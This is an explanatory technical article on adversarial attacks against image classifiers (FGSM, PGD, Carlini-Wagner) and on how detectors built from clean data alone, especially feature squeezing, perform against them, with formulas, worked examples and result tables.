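# Detecting adversarial examples without adversarial training data: how clean-only detectors fare against FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks

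## What do FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks do, and what does a detector do about them?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, then labelled it a gibbon. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reprints the network's confidence scores, which were 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it.

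Researchers first tried to build classifiers that label adversarial examples correctly, which proved difficult. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, wrote that no defence had yet managed it, and that several groups had therefore turned to detection, where a second mechanism flags suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them. Their claim was perhaps a little too strong, because Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on attacked images and kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under their strongest attacks, though only 46% on small colour photographs. Detection is also useful for triggering a response to an attack. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, mention an autonomous drone that returns to base on an alarm, and an online service whose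 operator blocks a malicious client.

A clean-only detector is one whose parameters, threshold and design choices all come from unattacked inputs. It appeals to defenders because they don't have to guess which attack will come. Tests of these detectors often use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW).

### Logits, gradients and norms

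An image classifier takes a list of pixel values $x$, which most of this literature puts on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits, $Z(x)$. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities,

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}},$$

and the classifier's label $C(x)$ is the class with the largest one.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy $J(x,y) = -\log F(x)_y$, where $F(x)_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class $y$. The loss is close to 0 when this probability is near 1, and it rises as the probability falls. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead, $\nabla_x J(x,y)$. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate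 at which the loss would rise if that value increased. Backpropagation, the standard way to get gradients in a network, computes all the entries in one pass.

A norm of $\delta = x' - x$, the difference between the altered and the original image, measures how slight the change is. The $L_0$ norm counts the pixels that differ. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, which can stay small when many pixels each change a little. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An attacker's perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest value the chosen norm may take.

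A common budget today is 8/255 in $L_\infty$, which two recent papers on detectors, *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Learning to Verify* (2026), both use. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value change by up to eight levels. A 32 by 32 pixel picture in three colours has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by the full amount gives an $L_2$ length of about 1.74. Budgets in different norms therefore can't be compared directly. None of the norms matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016).

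An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a class $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder because every successful one would also count as a successful untargeted attack.

### FGSM: one step of fixed size

Goodfellow and colleagues compute the adversarial image in a single line:

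$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

In FGSM, the attacker computes the gradient of the network's loss on the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and shifts every pixel by exactly epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes the targeted version, in which the attacker replaces the true label $y$ with the target class $t$ and subtracts the step to lower the loss for $t$.

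FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient because the $L_\infty$ limit lets each pixel value change by up to $\epsilon$, regardless of the others. If the loss were a linear function of the image, changing every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign would increase it most. For a linear score $w \cdot x$, a change $\eta$ adds $w \cdot \eta$, which is at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, or $\epsilon m n$ for $n$ pixel values with an average absolute weight $m$. The limit per pixel stays fixed while the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explain why invisible changes can affect a model's output so much.

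FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget exactly for logistic regression, which is linear up to its final squashing function. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, FGSM relies on a linear approximation, but with an epsilon of 0.1 it still made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of altered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Both budgets are large by present standards.

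### BIM and PGD: many small steps inside the budget

If the loss surface curves, the gradient at the original image soon stops being a good guide. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated the step with a smaller size $\alpha$, and recomputed the gradient each time:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\}.$$

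The basic iterative method (BIM) clips the image after each step. Clipping moves any pixel value more than epsilon from the original back to the edge of the allowed range, and keeps it a valid brightness. Kurakin and colleagues worked on the 0-to-255 scale, changed each pixel value by 1 per step, and used slightly more steps than it takes to change a value by epsilon.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compares the methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest perturbation budget (epsilon), but raising epsilon had almost no further effect until it reached 32 levels. BIM did better when epsilon was below 48, making finer changes that left the picture intact. None of these methods guarantees a misclassification, although the paper calls all their outputs "adversarial images", so anyone who scores a detector on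 them has to decide what to do with the images the classifier still labels correctly.

PGD is the same iteration with a random start. Mądry and colleagues begin from the problem that the attacker wants to solve, $\max_{\delta \in S} J(x+\delta, y)$, where $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and write the step as

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\right).$$

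Here $\Pi$ is projection, which moves a point to the nearest allowed point. For an $L_\infty$ budget, projection is the same clipping that BIM uses. For an $L_2$ budget, it moves the image straight back towards the original until the distance equals epsilon. The attacker starts at a random point inside the allowed region, then repeatedly takes a step and projects. FGSM can be seen as a one-step attempt at the same maximisation.

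Random starts help keep PGD from getting stuck, and Mądry and colleagues used them to test how much getting stuck matters. For each of five images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points. The runs ended at many different places, in directions from the original image that were roughly at right angles to one another, yet the final loss was nearly the same each time. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. This remains a conjecture, because the runs could have missed an isolated point with a far higher loss. The experiment also measured only the classifier's loss, so it doesn't show whether a detector would give the different end points the same score.

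*GraphRectify* runs PGD with settings that are now typical, taking 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Four steps in a constant direction from the original image would reach the edge of that budget, so PGD uses most of its steps to search along the boundary.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack: the smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and raise the loss as far as it will go. CW fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change that produces it. Carlini and Wagner designed it in 2016 to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded every time. They state the problem as

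$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that } C(x+\delta) = t \text{ and } x + \delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

A gradient method cannot work with the first condition directly, because a label either is $t$ or is not, and a small move usually changes nothing. So they replace it with a loss that falls smoothly as the target class gains ground. For the $L_2$ version the attacker minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

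The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It starts positive, reaches zero when the two tie, and turns negative once the target is ahead. The outer maximum stops this term from decreasing further once the target leads by $\kappa$ (kappa, the confidence setting). After that, moving the image further from the original only increases the total loss. With kappa at 0, the image ends up barely inside the target class. A larger kappa makes the model more confident in its mistake but requires a larger change to the image.

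The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the distance term dominates and the label never flips; if it is too large, the optimiser overshoots the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner choose $c$ by binary search, raising it after a failed attack and lowering it after a successful one, and keep the closest image that worked. They keep pixel values between 0 and 1 with the change of variables $x' = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and optimise over $w$, which can take any value.

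Basing the loss on logits helps the attack find smaller changes. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate losses, and the best found changes about a third as large as the worst, cross-entropy, which had been the usual choice. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image was around $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial one, so a value of $c$ large enough to start the search is hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. Logits change much more evenly along the way.

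In the experiments that compared the losses, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. That takes up to 200,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM. They also built $L_\infty$ and $L_0$ versions of the attack. The $L_\infty$ version keeps lowering the limit on how much any pixel can change until it finds no solution. The $L_0$ version freezes the pixels that matter least, a few at a time, until the attack fails.

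Later papers use the name "CW" more loosely. The "CW-style" attack in *GraphRectify* keeps the logit margin but runs for 40 projected steps inside an $L_\infty$ budget, so it is a form of PGD. *KoALA* (2025), another detection paper, reports CW results at an $L_\infty$ limit of 2/255, and *Learning to Verify* caps its version at an $L_2$ distance of 3.0. Detection rates "against CW" may therefore be measured on quite different images.

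### Two pixels, worked through

Take an image with two pixels and a linear classifier that labels it "cat" when

$$f(x) = 4x_1 + 3x_2 - 3$$

is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The image $x = (0.5, 0.5)$ has $f = 0.5$, so it is a cat.

FGSM raises the loss for "cat" by lowering $f$. Both weights are positive, so it darkens both pixels by $\epsilon$, which lowers $f$ by $7\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.05$ the image is still classified as a cat. At 0.1 it reaches (0.4, 0.4), where $f = -0.2$ and the label flips. At 0.2 it moves much further past the boundary. PGD's extra steps gain nothing here because the problem is linear. With a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.04, PGD passes through (0.46, 0.46) and (0.42, 0.42), overshoots, and is clipped back to (0.4, 0.4).

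For the smallest $L_2$ change there is an exact formula, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use as the building block of an attack on deep networks. One moves straight towards the boundary:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w = -\frac{0.5}{25}(4, 3) = (-0.08, -0.06).$$

This lands exactly on the boundary, so they lengthen the step by 2% to get across.

CW reaches the same point by search. Let $f$ be the cat logit and 0 the dog logit, with kappa at 0. For small $c$, the minimum lies at $\delta = -\frac{c}{2}(4,3)$, where $f = 0.5 - 12.5c$. The image is still classified as a cat at $c = 0.02$ and reaches the boundary at $c = 0.04$, the value that binary search converges to. Setting kappa to 0.5 requires $f$ to fall to $-0.5$, which doubles the distance.

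| Attack | New pixels | $f$ | $L_\infty$ change | $L_2$ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, epsilon 0.05 | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.15 (fails) | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| FGSM, epsilon 0.1 | (0.40, 0.40) | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.141 |
| FGSM, epsilon 0.2 | (0.30, 0.30) | −0.90 | 0.20 | 0.283 |
| Smallest $L_2$ change plus 2% | (0.418, 0.439) | −0.01 | 0.082 | 0.102 |
| Smallest $L_2$ change, kappa 0.5 | (0.34, 0.38) | −0.50 | 0.16 | 0.200 |

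The gap is wider on real networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran FGSM with the smallest epsilon that fooled a network on 90% of the images, and compared the average $L_2$ change with that of their own method, which searches for the smallest change that works. FGSM's change was about five times as large on one CIFAR-10 network and about 25 times as large on GoogLeNet. This is partly because FGSM limits the $L_\infty$ size of the change rather than its $L_2$ size. It is also because every image got the same epsilon, including those that needed much less.

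### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The score can be anything that tends to be higher for attacked inputs. In feature squeezing, for instance, it is how much simplifying the image changes the classifier's probabilities.

The threshold can come from clean data alone. Xu and colleagues choose one that no more than 5% of legitimate training inputs exceed. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) aims for 2% on clean development images, although it uses adversarial examples earlier to choose which features to examine.

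At a given threshold, a detector has a detection rate, the share of adversarial examples it flags, and a false positive rate, the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake. Some papers instead report how often the detector misses, such as the "bypass rate" in *Learning to Verify*, the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector accepts. Neither rate means much without the other, since a detector that flags 40% of all inputs at random has a detection rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 40%. Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that two detectors trained on adversarial examples reached 70% detection on CIFAR-10 only at a false positive rate of 40%.

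Even a 5% false positive rate can be high when attacks are rare. If ten of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, a detector with that rate raises about 500 false alarms and catches at most ten adversarial inputs.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls, and the AUC is the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean input. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose four clean inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and four adversarial ones score 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The adversarial input scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. A threshold of 0.75 catches half the attacks with no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.35 catches all of them but flags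 one clean input in four. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) is among the recent papers that report AUC, but a reader cannot work out the detection and false positive rates at a particular threshold from AUC alone.

A detection rate also depends on which attacked images it includes. Xu and colleagues separate successful adversarial examples from failed ones, which the classifier still labels correctly. Unless they say otherwise, their "detection rate" covers only the successful ones.

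### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner sort attackers into three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks the classifier alone, which is also called a static or oblivious attack. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector and searches for an input that fools both, typically by adding a term for the detector to the loss. This is called an adaptive attack. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and rely on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to work on another.

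An attacker's knowledge of the detector is separate from the choice of algorithm. FGSM, PGD and CW can each run against the classifier alone or against the classifier and detector together, and all four test attacks in *GraphRectify* target both. Carlini and Wagner treat the zero-knowledge test, run with a strong attack, as the minimum that any detector should pass, because an attacker who gets through without knowing about the detector would also get through knowing about it. Passing this test shows much less than failing it, since the attacker was not trying to avoid detection.

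## When can a detector be said to use no adversarial examples?

Reviews usually divide detectors by whether they were trained on attacked images. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, call a detector supervised if its designers used adversarial examples to design and train it, and unsupervised if they considered only clean data. But attacked images can affect a detector at several stages besides training. The review classes feature squeezing as unsupervised, and its threshold is set using only clean images, but Xu and colleagues chose which version to present as their best after seeing how many attacks each version caught.

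### Where adversarial examples get in

A detector most obviously uses adversarial examples when it trains a classifier on them, as KD+BU does in the review. KD+BU computes two scores for each image. Kernel density measures how closely clean training images of one class surround it, and Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the network's output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. A logistic regression then learns from clean, noisy and attacked images how to weight the two scores, and converts their weighted sum into a probability.

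A detector can also use adversarial examples to set how much weight each layer of the network gets, as *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) does. Its detector uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an image's activations, the values the network computes at each layer, lie from those typical of each class.

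Adversarial examples can also influence a detector less visibly, through its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, built a detector that compares each image with its $k$ nearest neighbours. They picked the $k$ with the highest AUC averaged across all their attacks, which was 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

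Xu and colleagues used attacks to choose which combination of squeezers (operations that simplify an image) to report. Attacks played a similar role in selecting the features of the 2026 sparse-autoencoder detector.

A detector's threshold can also depend on adversarial examples. Xu and colleagues mention that people typically pick the threshold with the highest training accuracy, which requires attacked examples. They rejected this practice because it can allow too many false alarms when attacks are rare. A detector that ends in a logistic regression gets its threshold from attacked images in much the same way. Aldahdooh and colleagues, for example, retrained the LID detector for each attack on CIFAR-10. After training on a PGD attack with an $L_1$ budget of 5 (the $L_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixels), it flagged no images, clean or attacked. After training on the same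 attack with a budget of 10, it flagged 24.7% of clean images. The weights changed along with the threshold, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. Feature squeezing, whose threshold was set on clean data, flagged 5.07% of clean images whatever the attack.

### Feature squeezing: a clean threshold and a chosen configuration

On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues tried eleven single squeezers and several combinations, setting each threshold on clean images. They reported the combination that did best across all the attacks. This combination reduces colour depth to 5 bits and applies two kinds of smoothing. Its reported detection rates come from the same attacks they used to choose it.

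Clean data can rule out some bad squeezers, but it doesn't identify the best one. Reducing CIFAR-10 colours to a single bit changes predictions on clean images so much that the threshold has to be 1.9997 on a scale that ends at 2, so a defender can tell that this squeezer is useless without running an attack. Xu and colleagues write that a lower threshold is always preferable because it makes the detector more sensitive. However, a defender who chose the single squeezer with the lowest threshold on CIFAR-10 would have got a smoothing filter that caught 48.4% of successful attacks, while a different smoothing filter caught 83.6%. The same rule would have given a detection rate 21 percentage points below that of the best single squeezer on ImageNet, and about 25 points below on MNIST.

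So the attacks did supply useful information. But the lowest-threshold rule is crude, and a combination of squeezers depends less on any single choice, so the selection probably improved the reported detector by less than these gaps. One remedy is to choose the configuration on one dataset and test it on another. Aldahdooh and colleagues in effect did this when they used the CIFAR-10 squeezers unchanged on SVHN and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

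### LID: a classifier trained on attacks

Ma and colleagues process clean images in batches of 100. They make an adversarial copy and a noisy copy of each image, scaling the noise to match the size of the attack. They then estimate the local intrinsic dimensionality of each version at each layer of the network. This measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, and the neighbours are always clean images. On CIFAR-10 this gives 26 numbers per image. They train a logistic regression on these numbers to separate the adversarial copies from the clean and noisy images.

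The noisy copies are included because a detector shouldn't flag ordinary random noise. They are not adversarial, but the size of their noise comes from an attack, so a defender without an attack couldn't produce exactly these copies.

Only the neighbours come from clean data, so the detector isn't clean-only as published. Ma and colleagues don't present it as clean-only, but as a baseline that shows how well LID characterises adversarial images. They also trained it on a one-step gradient attack and tested it on four others, which is closer to a test on unseen attacks, but the other attacks had probably influenced $k$. The detector's score on the one-step attack is identical to its score in the main experiment, so they probably kept the value of $k$ they had chosen using all the attacks.

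### Mahalanobis: clean distances, attacked weights

Lee and colleagues begin with clean images and their labels. At each layer $\ell$ they compute the mean activation $\hat\mu_{\ell,c}$ of every class $c$, and a single covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma_\ell$ for all classes together. The covariance matrix records how activations vary around their class means, so that a deviation counts for more in a direction where clean images vary little. The score at that layer is

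$$M_\ell(x) = \max_c \; -(f_\ell(x) - \hat\mu_{\ell,c})^\top \hat\Sigma_\ell^{-1} (f_\ell(x) - \hat\mu_{\ell,c}),$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ is the image's activation. This is minus the squared distance to the nearest class, so an unusual image has a very negative score.

The next two steps use adversarial examples. Before scoring an image, Lee and colleagues change it slightly in the direction that raises its score, which tends to separate normal images from abnormal ones. They choose the size of the change from eleven values between 0 and 0.2. They then combine the layers into a single score, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. They find the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by training a logistic regression on 10% of the test images, along with adversarial and noisy versions of those images. They tune the size of the change by cross-validation within the same 10%, and evaluate the detector on the other 90%.

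In their "known attack" test, the same attack produces the training and test examples. In the "unknown attack" test, they train on FGSM images and test on BIM, CW and DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The detector isn't trained on the attack it is tested on, but the logistic regression has already learned from FGSM which layers react to an attack and in which direction. BIM is also FGSM repeated in small steps, so it resembles the attack used in training. For one network on CIFAR-10, the AUC on CW fell only from 95.8% to 93.9% in this test, while on DeepFool it fell from 91.6% to 78.1%.

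Lee and colleagues write in the paper's introduction that one can tune the hyperparameters "only using in-distribution (training) samples", but their tuning was not clean-only because it used FGSM examples. The experiment behind the claim concerns out-of-distribution images, such as house numbers shown to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. The FGSM examples replaced such images during tuning.

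### Turning a supervised detector into a clean-only one

Anyone who wants to use LID or Mahalanobis distance as a clean-only baseline has to replace the logistic regression, most simply with a threshold on one layer's score. Lee and colleagues plot the AUC of single layers at detecting DeepFool examples, and find that early layers often do better than the last. Choosing the best layer from that plot would make the detector depend on adversarial examples, but a defender can stay clean-only by settling on the last layer beforehand.

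Using a single layer can also make the detector much less effective. In the test on house numbers, the detector without the nudge or the extra layers caught 54.5% of the house-number images at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 96.4% for the full version. These images were unfamiliar rather than adversarial, so the loss on adversarial examples could be larger or smaller.

Keeping all the layers is also a problem, because some may be useless. When Ma and colleagues tested single layers on CIFAR-10 with the CW attack, LID began to separate the attacked images only in the last 8 of the 26 layers. A logistic regression can give the other layers weights near zero. Someone with only clean data cannot tell which layers to ignore, and an equal average would come mostly from layers that carry little information.

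A defender who knows how clean scores are distributed can set a threshold without using attacks. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) notes that if activations are Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution. With ten features in a layer, for example, 5% of clean inputs should have a squared distance above 18.3. If the detector tests ten layers, setting each test to flag 0.5% of clean inputs keeps the total at or below 5%. According to the paper, the Gaussian assumption may not suit intermediate layers, partly because their activations can't be negative and may form several clusters.

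An empirical percentile, like the 5% cut-off in feature squeezing, avoids the assumption. It works well enough if there are plenty of clean images and future inputs resemble them. Xu and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 5% on ImageNet, but their detector flagged 8.3% of the held-out clean images.

One-class models learn the region that clean data occupy. Neural-network invariant checking (NIC) trains one-class support vector machines on each layer's activations and on the predictions from successive layers, then combines their outputs with a final one-class model. The setting $\nu$ (nu) limits the share of training points that may fall outside the region. Aldahdooh and colleagues set it to 0.1 in the final model and got false positive rates of about 10% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. NIC uses every layer without information about how attacks change them.

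These replacements produce different detectors from the published ones, so results for "clean-only LID" are weak evidence about the detector Ma and colleagues built, and vice versa.

The table covers three other detectors. MagNet trains networks to reconstruct clean images and flags images that the networks reconstruct badly. The PCA detector flags images that vary too much in the directions where clean images vary least. The MMD test (maximum mean discrepancy) compares a batch of inputs with a clean batch. Aldahdooh and colleagues list MMD as supervised, but in the procedure they describe, the adversarial images are only the batch under test, and the result is compared with a value obtained by shuffling the two batches together, so the test doesn't seem to need a known attack.

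| Detector | Set with clean data | Set with adversarial examples | Clean-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Threshold | Choice of squeezers to report | Except for the configuration |
| Sparse-autoencoder detector | Threshold | Choice of features | No |
| LID | Pool of neighbours | Logistic regression, $k$ | No |
| KD+BU | Kernel densities | Logistic regression | No |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | Means, covariances | Layer weights, size of nudge | No |
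| Mahalanobis, one layer fixed beforehand | Mean, covariance, threshold | Nothing | Yes |
| NIC | One-class models | Nothing in training | Yes, in training |
| MagNet | Reconstruction networks, threshold | Nothing in training | Yes, in training |
| PCA detector | Components, threshold | Nothing in training | Yes, in training |
| MMD test on batches | Reference batch | Nothing in the test itself | Yes, in the test itself |

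A strict ban on using adversarial examples in any design choice would exclude some of the detectors marked "yes". The PCA detector, for instance, was designed after its inventors noticed that adversarial images vary more in the late components. Most published ideas were presumably tested against an attack before publication. It seems more useful to ask how much information from adversarial examples went into the design, and one observation about a score provides much less than fitting 26 weights.

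### Is it better to leave attacks out?

The argument for training only on clean images is that the defender doesn't have to guess the attack, whereas a detector trained on known attacks may learn features specific to them. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained one detector, based on the pixel statistics of natural photographs, only on PGD images. On CIFAR-10 it caught 93% of PGD images with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255. It caught only 5% to 14% of those with an $L_1$ or $L_2$ budget while flagging 6.6% of clean images, so at the low end it did worse than flagging images at random.

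The argument against is that clean data shows how a score normally varies, but not whether an attack will raise or lower it. The detector's designer has to assume a direction, which may be wrong. Feature squeezing assumes that attacked images change more than clean ones when squeezed. Yet against PGD at 16/255 in the same comparison, it flagged 0.2% of the attacked images and 5.1% of the clean ones. The LID detector, after training on this attack, caught 99.2% of the attacked images with a false positive rate of 0.3%.

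The score direction learned from one attack can be wrong for another, though. Ma and colleagues trained a detector on a one-step attack, with Bayesian uncertainty as its only feature. Its AUC was 2.65% on BIM images that had gone through 50 steps. An AUC that low means that the score separates the adversarial images from the rest almost perfectly, but ranks them in the wrong order. When they trained on the BIM images instead, the AUC was 97.3%. They attribute this to the 50 steps moving an image far past the decision boundary, where the network is even more certain than it is about clean images.

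A defender can avoid the choice by flagging scores that are unusual in either direction, as one-class models in effect do, though this adds some false alarms on the side where no attack lies. NIC caught all the PGD images at 16/255, almost all of which feature squeezing missed. Over 18 attack settings on CIFAR-10, NIC detected an average of 78.7% of adversarial images and the LID detector 67.1%, both at an average false positive rate of about 10%, even though the LID detector had trained on each attack before being tested on it.

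## How well does feature squeezing detect each attack?

Feature squeezing simplifies an image slightly and measures how much the classifier's prediction changes. Reducing the number of colours in a clean photograph or blurring it slightly should barely change the prediction. An adversarial change depends on exact pixel values, so the same simplification may destroy it and restore the correct label. Xu and colleagues flag an image when the two predictions differ too much.

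Feature squeezing compares the model's predictions on the original and squeezed images instead of trusting the squeezed image's label, because a squeezer alone is easy to fool. If the squeezer rounds every pixel to black or white, an attacker can submit an image that looks plain grey, with each pixel at 0.49 or 0.51. Rounding then turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. The grey image and the picture would get very different predictions, so the comparison catches this trick.

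### Three ways to squeeze an image

The first squeezer reduces the number of colours. To reduce a pixel value $v$ to $i$ bits, Xu and colleagues compute

$$Q_i(v) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\left((2^i - 1)\,v\right)}{2^i - 1}.$$

Squeezing to four bits leaves 16 possible pixel values between 0 and 1, spaced 1/15, or about 0.067, apart. Suppose an attacker raises a pixel by 0.031, about 8/255. A pixel at 0.40 moves to 0.431. Multiplied by 15, these values are 6 and 6.465, which both round to 6, so both become 0.40 and the change vanishes. A pixel at 0.43 moves to 0.461. Multiplied by 15, these values are 6.45 and 6.915, which round to 6 and 7, so the squeezed pixel goes from 0.400 to 0.467 and the change more than doubles, to about 0.067.

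If pixel values were spread evenly, a change of 0.031 would push about 47% of pixels across a rounding boundary. Rounding would enlarge the change on those pixels and remove it from the rest, leaving the average at 0.031. Rounding presumably helps by breaking up the pattern the attacker computed. With five bits, the values are only 0.032 apart, so the same change would push nearly every pixel across a boundary.

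Rounding works best on MNIST, where most pixels are already close to black or white. When pixels are rounded to one bit with a cut-off of 0.5, a change of 0.30 has no effect on a pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80. One-bit rounding raised the classifier's accuracy on images attacked with the $L_\infty$ version of CW from 0% to 100% and lowered its accuracy on clean digits by 0.1 percentage points.

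The second squeezer, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. A 2 by 2 window has two middle values, and Xu and colleagues take the larger. If three pixels in the window are 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 and the attacker sets the fourth to 1, the output is 0.32. The filter is therefore useful against $L_0$ attacks, which change a few pixels by a lot. It raised accuracy from 0% to 88% on CIFAR-10 images that the $L_0$ version of CW had pushed towards the next class in the list, while 4-bit rounding raised it to only 7%. However, the filter reduced accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3%.

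Non-local smoothing, the third squeezer, takes the small patch around each pixel, finds similar patches elsewhere in the image, and averages them. This cancels out noise that averages zero but keeps edges, because the similar patches share them. The CIFAR-10 detector compares 3 by 3 patches within a 13 by 13 area.

### The score and its threshold

If $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ are the squeezers and $F$ gives the classifier's probabilities, the score of an image is

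$$s(x) = \max_j \|F(x) - F(q_j(x))\|_1.$$

The $L_1$ distance adds up the absolute differences over all the classes. Suppose the classifier gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 10% on the original input, then "dog" 25% and "cat" 75% on the squeezed one. Each probability changes by 0.65, so the score is 1.3. Half the score is the share of the probability that has moved between classes, so the score can't exceed 2.

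Xu and colleagues take the maximum score across squeezers because different squeezers undo different attacks and the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. The maximum also raises the scores of clean images, since it uses whichever squeezer changes the prediction most, and this raises the threshold. Allowing false alarms on at most 5% of clean training images gives a threshold of 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.1402 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 on ImageNet. A tiny shift in the predicted probabilities is therefore enough to raise an alarm on MNIST, while more than half of the probability has to move on CIFAR-10.

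This high threshold comes mostly from the median filter. On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone needs a threshold of 1.13, while 5-bit rounding needs 0.33 and the non-local filter 0.29. All three share one threshold in the joint detector, so 5-bit rounding and the non-local filter lose most of their sensitivity. The joint detector catches 84.5% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10, only slightly more than the 83.6% that the median filter catches alone.

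### Results by attack

For each dataset, Xu and colleagues attacked the first 100 test images that the classifier labelled correctly. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were untargeted. The targeted attacks were the three versions of CW and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes a few pixels that have a strong effect on the target class's score. The researchers ran each targeted attack twice, once aiming for the next class in the list and once for the class with the lowest predicted probability. They added an equal number of clean images and split the combined set randomly in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it.

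The table gives the percentage of successful adversarial examples that the joint detector detected. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the next class and the second for the least likely class.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 20.8 | 43.4 |
| BIM | 97.9 | 55.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepFool | not tested | 77.4 | 78.6 |
| CW, $L_\infty$ | 100 / 100 | 98.1 / 100 | 97.9 / 100 |
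| CW, $L_2$ | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 91.5 / 100 |
| CW, $L_0$ | 91.1 / 93.8 | 98.1 / 100 | 98.2 / 100 |
| JSMA | 100 / 100 | 83.7 / 88.5 | not tested |
| All attacks | 98.2 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| False positive rate | 4.0 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
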